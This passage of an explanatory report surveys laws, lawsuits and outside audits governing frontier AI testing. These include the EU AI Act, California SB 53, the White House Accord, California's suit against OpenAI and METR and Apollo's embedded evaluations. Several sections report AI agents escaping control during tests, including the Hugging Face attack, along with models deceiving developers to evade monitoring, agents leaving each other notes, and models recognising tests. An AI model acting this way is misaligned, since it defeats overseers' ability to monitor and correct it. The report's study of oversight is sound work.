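| Illinois, SB 315 | Safety audits | Independent auditor, every year | Audits from 2028 |
| Executive Order 14409 | Nothing compulsory | Government tests, if the developer agrees | June 2026 |
| White House Accord | Monitoring during training and use, by agreement | External auditor, by agreement | September 2026 |

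### The EU's duty to test

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The law presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must evaluate such a model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, red-team it and document the attacks. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against hackers.

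A single numerical threshold is a crude way to decide who has these duties. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice assumed that the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, but they warned in 2025 that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. The European Commission can change the threshold. If it doesn't, its AI Office may have to spread its attention over many models that could not do great harm, as well as the few that could.

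The Act does not specify what state-of-the-art testing involves, so most of the detail is in the voluntary Code that the Future of Life Institute reproduces. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, but a company that doesn't sign still has to comply with Article 55 and show the Commission how it does so.

Signatories to the Code divide each major risk into measurable tiers of dangerous capability and describe the safeguards they would need at each tier. At least one tier must lie above anything the model has reached, so that there is always a higher threshold as models improve. Signatories must also include a safety margin to allow for tests that fail to draw out a model's full abilities, abilities it gains after testing, and safeguards that attackers get around. They may continue to develop, release or use a model only if they find the remaining risk acceptable. Otherwise, they must add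 safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead, and withhold or withdraw the model where necessary.

This resembles the stopping rule that companies accepted in Seoul. Companies still set the tiers and judge the risk themselves, but now they have to justify both to a regulator that can disagree. By the time of release, a signatory tells the AI Office in detail why it considers the risk acceptable, how it made the decision, and whether outsiders influenced it. It also lists the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold, which engineers call defeaters in a safety case. The signatory also gives the AI Office its unredacted safety framework and, with each update, explains what changed and why. The public sees much less because the Act protects confidential information that companies give to regulators.

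The Code requires independent external evaluators to test a model as well, unless the model is at least as safe as another that has already been through the full process. A developer is also exempt if it started looking for qualified evaluators early, for instance with a public call lasting 20 business days, and still couldn't appoint any. It must then treat the missing tests as an extra source of uncertainty when it judges the risk. This second exemption is probably unavoidable while good evaluators are scarce, but it could excuse a company that offers terms no good evaluator would accept.

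After release, signatories give some outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. This does not apply to models that qualify for the first exemption. A company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

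Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on these models. It can demand documents, examine a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers are useful only if the AI Office has people who can tell a good evaluation from a bad one. In 2025 the experts who led the drafting wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and they urged the Commission to change hiring rules that made it hard to attract the best technical talent. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Signatories accept duties during development anyway, but a developer that hasn't signed could argue that an accident like the one at Hugging Face is outside the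 Act.

### Europe's postponed rule on thresholds

The EU AI Act comes closest to a scientific standard in Article 9, which covers high-risk systems. These include systems for hiring, credit and education, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Before selling these systems, makers must test them against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined in advance and that suit the intended purpose.

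Suppose a company makes software that sorts job applications. It decides in advance that the software may wrongly reject at most 5 percent of qualified applicants, and that the rates for men and women may differ by at most 1 percentage point. In testing, the software wrongly rejects 3 percent of qualified men and 6 percent of qualified women. With equal numbers of each, the average is 4.5 percent, which is within the first limit, but the 3-point gap exceeds the second. The company can't now claim that only the average mattered. It could have chosen more lenient limits at the start, but a regulator could then have asked why it chose them.

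An amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed these duties. They now begin on December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring (sixteen months later than planned) and on August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products (a year later). The delay gives makers time to prepare, and the technical standards they were supposed to follow were not ready. But it also means the EU's clearest rule on how to judge a test is not yet in force. Once it is, it will apply to a general-purpose model only if someone builds the model into a high-risk system.

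### State laws on frameworks and audits

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety and testing obligations on developers of large models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and set up a working group. The group's report became the basis for SB 53 (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*). Legislators removed a requirement for independent safety audits from SB 53 before passing it.

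The law's main duties fall on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. These developers must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The duty to comply matters most because it lets the state enforce a company's own framework. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can bring a case.

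By the time a developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Google's 22-day delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro would therefore probably be illegal today, though a company might still try to argue that an "experimental" release is mainly for evaluation, which the law exempts. Every three months, the developer must also send the state a summary of the risks from internal use. Few other American or European rules are this specific about models the public can't yet use.

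A duty to follow one's own framework perversely binds companies that make vague promises less than those that make specific ones. The state can check whether a company kept a promise of 300 runs by outside testers, but a promise of "appropriate testing" commits it to very little. Companies can also change their frameworks, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause. SB 53 allows this if the developer publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The EU's Code is stricter here because it requires a framework to be at least state of the art, so a signatory that weakened its framework too far would no longer be following the Code.

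New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and follows the Californian pattern. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's SB 315 will require developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, a requirement California dropped. An auditor can find out whether a company ran the tests it promised, which outsiders mostly can't learn from a published report. But if the framework is vague, even a thorough auditor may have little to compare the company's conduct with.

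In September 2026, Newsom signed two California bills on AI audits. SB 813 requires a state agency to decide by January 1, 2028, how it will officially recognise independent verification organisations, which are expert bodies that assess AI risks. From 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who conducts or sells audits of compliance with the state's AI rules to join a public register and meet standards of independence. An auditor who breaks the rules can lose that registration.

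*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. McNerney's office, calls SB 813 a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessments. But the framework applies to the assessors, and the full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that the law does not require any developer to hire one or undergo an audit. Independent testing was voluntary before the two laws, as CIO Dive noted, and remains so in California.

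A developer may still want an audit for its own protection. Under SB 813, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard counts as relevant evidence but does not decide the case. That could encourage careful companies to seek audits, and insurers or large customers might ask for them. The companies that most need an audit are the least likely to volunteer for one, which is the usual argument for a duty like the one in Illinois.

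### Executive Order 14409 and the White House Accord

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the government to set up a voluntary scheme for examining frontier models before public release. Under Executive Order 14409, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days, and officials are to measure the model's hacking ability with a classified benchmark. A developer that offers the full 30 days, which is about 21 working days, would just meet the testing organisations' standard of 20.

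A classified benchmark is hard to train on, but it is also hard for outsiders to check for mistakes. The government does not appear to have published the framework for the scheme, so outsiders can't tell what result would worry officials or how they would respond. Companies face no penalty for declining to take part.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is also voluntary. Trump signed it on September 29 with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the one-page text as four layers of control. Companies monitor their models during training and deployment for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and unintended access to other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes faults, and an external auditor independently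 assesses the controls. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the team and the auditor.

The Accord covers training, when models did most of the known damage in 2026. This improves on the White House commitments of 2023, which tied red teaming to public releases. But none of the four layers commits a company to run a particular test, publish the results, or stop a release when an auditor finds something wrong. The signatories say only that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time". Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains many of the same ideas.

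CNA reported that officials met the six companies on December 3 and agreed on deadlines. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for internal controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that day to review compliance, which is weaker wording than the rest.

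An auditor hired in December may have to start work before there is a minimum standard to audit against, and the board committee could meet on the day the standard is due. Companies can still use the first weeks to give auditors access and agree on methods, but an early board review will probably show more about whether each company has set up its controls than about whether they work.

The companies have also promised to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring point out that this could raise antitrust concerns, and that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development. A law requiring the same controls would reduce the antitrust risk, since companies would no longer need to agree among themselves on how careful to be.

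### The United Kingdom and China

The United Kingdom has one of the world's best testing bodies in AISI, but no law obliges developers to submit their models to it. The government's AI update of September 2026 listed no bill on frontier models, and a week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for comprehensive legislation and a single regulator. China is stricter about services open to the public. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms, and a 2024 technical standard sets a numerical pass mark, which is rare in this field. Reviewers check the answers to at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent must be acceptable. But that pass rate would be far too low for questions about nerve agents, and the standard also counts political content that the state forbids as a safety failure.

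### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour for a model at that level, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

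OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the wording of its framework ambiguous and said it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. It did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability.

Whoever is right, the exchange shows a weakness in enforcing rules that a company writes for itself. OpenAI drafted the rule, assessed the model, and then explained what the rule meant. A court could reject that explanation, but California does not appear to have brought a case over the complaint.

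### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over its conduct in testing. "Don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards," Attorney General Rob Bonta said in NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The suit followed an investigation that Bonta had announced in August and a subpoena described in his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Alabama had issued its own subpoena on August 24, seeking answers about a lack of oversight and adequate safeguards, according to the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026).

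The California Attorney General's Office names two laws on the first page of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is the civil law on public nuisances, meaning conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. The first page does not name SB 53, though a claim under the Unfair Competition Law can rest on breaches of other laws.

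One possible reason for this choice is that SB 53 narrowly defines the incidents developers have to report, while the Unfair Competition Law has no such limit. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the attack on Hugging Face would not qualify on that ground. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also qualify in some circumstances.

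Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own policies and falsely assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight. He calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known kinds of weakness and without proper supervision. He also alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. According to the complaint, the company has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

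OpenAI says California is singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the company pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. It also said it had worked constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

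Bonta's point about supervision looks stronger than his objection that OpenAI removed safeguards from models during tests. Testers often have good reason to remove safeguards, but OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not run its usual monitors on the evaluation that led to the attack. If OpenAI also told customers that it constantly monitored such tests, the state's deception claim could succeed even if the court finds nothing wrong with dangerous testing itself. The nuisance claim may be more difficult because the known break-ins affected particular organisations. The state has to persuade the court that the risk to everyone else is serious enough, and that it outweighs the social value of testing in this way.

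The state wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalize each defendant $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). The total could be much larger if the court instead counted, for example, each customer who received a misleading statement. Even so, a court order on how OpenAI contains and monitors its tests would probably matter more than the money.

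California also has a lot to lose if it drives AI companies away. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money has helped turn a budget deficit into a projected surplus. The state sued anyway, which suggests that the threat of enforcement is real, at least after an incident this public.

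### Other lawsuits and the federal inquiry

Four days before Bonta sued, four non-profits prepared a broader case under the same Unfair Competition Law against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they allege that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent harm from systems they can't reliably control. Much of their evidence consists of the companies' own warnings, such as Anthropic's statement to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

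Unlike the attorney general, a private plaintiff under this law normally has to show that it lost money or property because of the unfair practice. That could be a serious obstacle for organisations whose main concern is future catastrophe. The case may also discourage disclosure, because lawyers will advise companies to publish fewer frank warnings about risk if those warnings can be used as evidence against them. Courts could limit this effect by distinguishing companies that disclose a danger and act on it from those that disclose it and carry on regardless.

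The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a national ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, is also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, an official confirmed to Reuters on September 30, 2026. According to Axios, the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps to promote the industry his agency is investigating, as one of the four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created in October to coordinate federal policy and keep America ahead in AI.

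These cases could give voluntary promises legal force without a new statute. A company that advertises rigorous tests and doesn't run them may be taken to court under laws against deception. Those laws would not apply to a company that never promised to test its models, because it has not misled anyone about testing.

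## How outsiders check the developers' tests

Courts, customers and regulators can rarely tell from a developer's own account whether it tested a model as well as it says. An outsider can check for them, but only as far as the developer allows. Some outsiders see only the finished model. Others get a version without safeguards, see the internal evidence behind a published claim, or work inside the company.

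### What each kind of access can confirm

Anyone can test a released model through its public interface (the app or connection that customers use), and this is enough to disprove some claims. If a company says its chatbot won't explain how to make a nerve agent, and an outsider gets an explanation that an expert confirms, the claim is false. Confirming a claim this way is much harder. When the chatbot refuses, the outsider can't tell whether the model lacks the information, a filter blocked the answer, or the model was responding to signs of a test. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue that evaluators therefore have to go beyond the public interface and study a model's internals. Apollo Research (2026) gives evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise tests, as a further reason for deeper access.

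A version without safeguards helps separate these explanations, because its failures are less likely to be refusals. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the US government's testing centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and that developers frequently gave it models with reduced or removed safeguards. Anthropic also let the centre and UK AISI attack several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it uses against jailbreaks, before deployment. With both kinds of access, outsiders can check what a model can do and how well its filters work. They still can't see how the company reached its own conclusions, and it may, for example, have tested 20 versions of a model and published only the best result.

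To check some of a developer's claims, outsiders need internal evidence, such as training records, unpublished results or the full text of a redacted report. For example, if a developer claims that it never rewarded a model for hiding mistakes, somebody has to look at what the graders rewarded in training. Apollo Research suggests that an independent reviewer could examine such sensitive material and publish only the conclusion, much as STREAM proposes for hazardous test details. The developer could then support its claim without revealing its methods to rivals.

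Even complete documents may not describe what people do. Nobody could have learned from a system card, for example, that OpenAI's on-call staff let the ExploitGym evaluation continue after the alert in June 2026. An outsider who works in the company might notice something like this, and could also check whether staff follow the safety framework when a launch date is close.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

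METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how much an outsider can learn from a developer's internal evidence. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that these reports go beyond system cards by assessing the overall danger from Anthropic's models. According to its *Featured Research*, METR reviewed a pilot report in October 2025 and a report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. In May it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 report.

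For the March review, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted sabotage report. METR (2026) then judged the redactions in the public version on four criteria, including their scope. This judgement helps readers of that version, who can't tell whether a missing passage contains a trade secret or a weak point in the argument.

The May review examined Anthropic's argument about the risk of a catastrophe if Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automated research and development. METR (2026) drew partly on evidence from an earlier review, including five passages missing from a public report, a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark where its conclusions relied on non-public evidence, so readers know when they are taking its word.

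This review has two versions. METR (2026) wrote the updated one to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report, and an appendix explains how the two differ. Publishing both is good practice, because if only the later version were public, Anthropic could correct a weak passage and readers would never learn that a reviewer had objected to it.

Reviewers can't easily tell whether the evidence they are given is complete, though they can judge whether it supports an argument. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps, according to The Indian Express's *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Investigators who missed the gaps would have worked from a partial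 record without knowing it.

METR has also examined several developers at once. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, so it could assess the risk from agents working inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

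That assessment covered one month, ending on March 16. OpenAI's agents began leaving notes for one another in May, so no review in March could have found them. UK AISI has proposed repeating tests whenever the risk may have changed. The risk might change, for example, if a developer connects a model to new tools or outside researchers find a way to improve its performance.

### Six METR researchers inside Anthropic

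An evaluator who stays inside the company can follow such changes as they happen. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff can share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

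Customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models remain off limits to the six evaluators. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic excluded architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors. The company says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when an assessment depends on them. An assessment might depend on them if a new design let a model do more of its reasoning in a form nobody can read, because monitors that rely on written reasoning would then miss more. To prevent leaks, the six evaluators also have to work apart from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see their work.

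METR may publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, though it can require redactions in narrow categories they agreed on beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, without revealing the redacted content.

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is setting up for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge in public. The top tier adds employee-level access, which only METR has.

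Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure, whereas six people will spend most of their time just keeping up with Anthropic's documents.

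A rough calculation supports him. Suppose a company has 1,000 internal incident reports, one of which reveals a serious problem, and examiners have time to read 200 chosen at random. They have a 20 percent chance of reading that report. If there are five such reports, the chance of finding at least one rises to about 67 percent (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). Good examiners improve on these odds by asking employees where to look, so being able to talk freely with staff is as valuable as access to files.

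Unlike a bank examiner, METR also doesn't work for an authority that can order the company it examines to change. It can only publish, so its findings matter only if Anthropic, its customers or a government acts on them.

### OpenAI's four pilots

In September, Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access". On November 16, the company signed agreements with four organisations, each with its own task. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that evaluators would receive some of the resources its researchers use, such as checkpoints, source code and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs.

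| Evaluator | What it examines | What it sees | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment staff see | Its own assessments, with narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Agreed models and records, and approved staff | Two reports, with redactions |
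| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints and records from that run | Findings, with redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, tests and results | Findings, but none about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal activity of models during training | Model internals | Some findings; the main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

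The time limits also differ. Apollo's team of six has four months, and Transluce has six weeks. A second assessment of about eight weeks is planned for early 2027. Press reports on METR's place at Anthropic mention no end date.

Apollo's task is the most clearly defined. It will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. These resemble the claims in a safety case. Apollo couldn't settle the first or third by examining only finished models, so it gets training data, the rewards models received, and records of behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged. OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because it is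 unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

METR asked to analyse internal incidents, giving the Hugging Face attack as an example, but OpenAI agreed to a scope that it acknowledged in a footnote was "less expansive" than METR's proposal. METR can decide what to look for within the chosen training run. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, depends on further agreement.

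Goodfire is the least like an outside check. Its work could make OpenAI's models safer, but it mainly gives OpenAI's own engineers better tools. thezvi thought it looked much like contract work. He also repeated a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The reported refusal is some evidence that Goodfire wants to stay independent.

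His main criticism is that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is the most serious gap in the programme, because over the previous year OpenAI's staff missed warnings and let a run continue for hours after an alert. The pilots could show that OpenAI's monitors work well without showing whether anyone responds to their alerts.

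### The objections of the dismissed researchers

Three OpenAI safety researchers who had worked closely with METR on the Hugging Face investigation lost their jobs before the announcement. According to thezvi, OpenAI said they had inappropriately shared information during an outside safety collaboration. All three regard the pilots as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI for small improvements in access, and asking colleagues why the talks were happening when Altman had already committed the company.

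Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two organisations that investigated the attack. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), he called the September promise "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He thinks embedded auditing can work only if auditors have the same access as employees and are not confined to one specific job.

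Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work, and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. Apollo can speak freely only with people OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An engineer who wants to report that a manager ignored an alert would therefore have to do so with the company's knowledge. After the dismissals, few are likely to try, whether or not they were justified.

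OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said evaluators can ask to talk to employees who aren't on the approved list. Both points are reasonable for a first attempt, and companies need to know who has seen their secrets. But the critics are holding OpenAI to a standard its chief executive announced, so the lack of an industry standard doesn't rebut their criticism. Anthropic's arrangement also shows that a company can give evaluators more freedom than OpenAI does.

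### What evaluators may publish

The right to publish was in dispute for weeks before either agreement. Dario Amodei had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". Yet according to the Reuters report in The Indian Express, on October 5 both companies were still seeking strict control over publication because they feared findings could reveal trade secrets. Some existing contracts bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without a company's consent.

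Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It had told evaluators it had worked with before that they controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports. It said it redacts confidential information and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

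Apollo's published terms allow OpenAI to request the removal of confidential material, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. This gives OpenAI considerable power over the evidence readers see, though no veto over Apollo's conclusions. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and how well readers can assess them.

Under a special rule for conversations with employees, Apollo can publish what they say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds the same thing independently. For example, if an engineer says that one set of training tasks rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes, Apollo might be able to confirm this from the records of rewards. If it can't, and OpenAI declines to confirm the claim, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't reveal what the engineer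 said.

The rule has a legitimate purpose, because an engineer can be wrong and a company should be able to correct a misunderstanding. It works less well when the information is embarrassing and exists only in people's memories. Transluce faces a stricter limit. It can't share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so OpenAI can in effect keep those findings from the public by not releasing the model.

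Trade secrets make these disputes hard to avoid, since the details that matter most for judging a risk may also be the ones competitors want. Evaluators can help by guarding secrets well. METR (2026) described its precautions in February, including allowing logins only from approved devices and letting researchers see records only from models they have permission to examine. Someone later stole one of METR's keys, so developers have some reason to worry.

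Evaluators also have secrets, such as the questions in a private test. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that outside evaluation needs to protect both the evaluator's secrets and the developer's. OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed having their own employees observe embedded evaluators at work. This might prevent leaks, but it would also show the company what the evaluators were examining.

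### Who pays and who chooses

An evaluator that depends on a developer for income has a reason to be lenient. METR avoids this by refusing payment from the companies for its evaluations. It is funded by donations from individuals and foundations and by public money, including from UK AISI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. METR still needs companies to give it access to their models and free use of them, which they do.

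Access can therefore create the same pressure as money. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report about the Hugging Face attack after OpenAI commented on it. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from the non-public information OpenAI had redacted, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. But they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report.

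This choice is understandable, since a harsher report might have prevented any more like it. But critics of company-controlled access would predict the same choice, and readers can't tell how much milder it made the report.

Anthropic says its evaluators should have no stake in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it. METR appears to meet that condition. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, is harder to reconcile with it. Anthropic has named Faculty as an evaluator, and according to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards. Accenture therefore has a lot to lose from a dispute with Anthropic, though Faculty's technical work may be excellent. Critics compare such arrangements to the conflicts of interest in accounting, where companies hire their own auditors, and conclude that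 only state regulation would be adequate.

A company that chooses its evaluator has influence over the evaluation even if it pays nothing. It can pick an organisation whose views it already knows, or one that specialises in problems the company has already solved. According to The AI Tea, Anthropic's policy offers a partial remedy by letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body meant to put the public's interest first, approve external reviewers. The trust has a less direct stake in a launch than a product manager does, but it is still part of Anthropic's structure. A stronger remedy would be for developers to pay into a common fund and for a regulator to assign the evaluators.

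More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have signed an open letter on minimum conditions for evaluators, which include independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. METR separately proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication. If all evaluators refused to work on weaker terms, a company could not switch to a more obliging one. But evaluators cannot work without the companies' models, and a newcomer may accept poor terms to gain experience.

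There are also too few evaluators for anyone to be very selective. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and developers have discussed barring people embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets but worsen the shortage of experts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls the field relatively new and maintains that outside assessments complement internal safety work but can't replace it, because internal teams know their systems better. They do, as Apollo Research concedes, but Apollo argues that detecting scheming takes different skills from building models, and that one group of specialists could serve several developers. Such a group can form only if outside reviews become normal practice, because a single cooperative company won't provide enough work.

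### How to judge an evaluator

When evaluators are scarce, a developer may hire a poor one and still claim that outsiders have checked its model. The EU's AI Office is working on a way to prevent this, because developers of the most capable models may need outside evaluators to meet their legal duties. At a workshop on July 15, 2026, it presented a proposal for scoring evaluators on qualification and independence to experts from 19 organisations. On October 21, it published a report on the discussion.

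A qualified evaluator should know both the relevant field, such as virology, and how to evaluate models. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* proposes that an independent evaluator be free of the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. Participants welcomed the proposal but asked for clarification, including on how to score financial and managerial independence. The AI Office says its views may still change.

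How the scores are combined will affect which organisation ranks highest. In a hypothetical scheme with up to 10 points for each quality, a firm owned by a developer's largest investor might get 10 for expertise and 1 for independence, an average of 5.5. A university team with 5 points for each would average 5 and rank lower, although it is the safer choice. A minimum score for each quality would solve this, but it would exclude some of the few organisations that know the subject best.

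Evaluators have also been developing their own standard. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 covers the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations, and METR (2025) reports that its staff contributed to the standard. Evaluators know from experience which conditions ruin an assessment, so it makes sense for them to help write it. But it would also apply to them, which is a good reason for a public body to have its own criteria.

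AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, has proposed grading audits by how much confidence they deserve. Its *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) describes four assurance levels, from audits of limited duration up to continuous verification that should be reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A thorough audit could still conclude that a model is dangerous. Under this approach, a review of documents that the company selected deserves less confidence than an audit in which the auditor can search the company's records freely.

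None of these standards directly measures what share of the faults an evaluator finds. Two evaluators could estimate this by checking the same records separately, which would reveal more about their skill than a list of their qualifications. Suppose one finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second found half of the first one's faults, so its 10 are probably about half of all the faults, which puts the total at around 20. Together they found 16, so about 4 remain undiscovered. The estimate is too low if both tend to overlook the same faults, and few companies will want to pay for the same work twice.

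### Government testers in Britain and the United States

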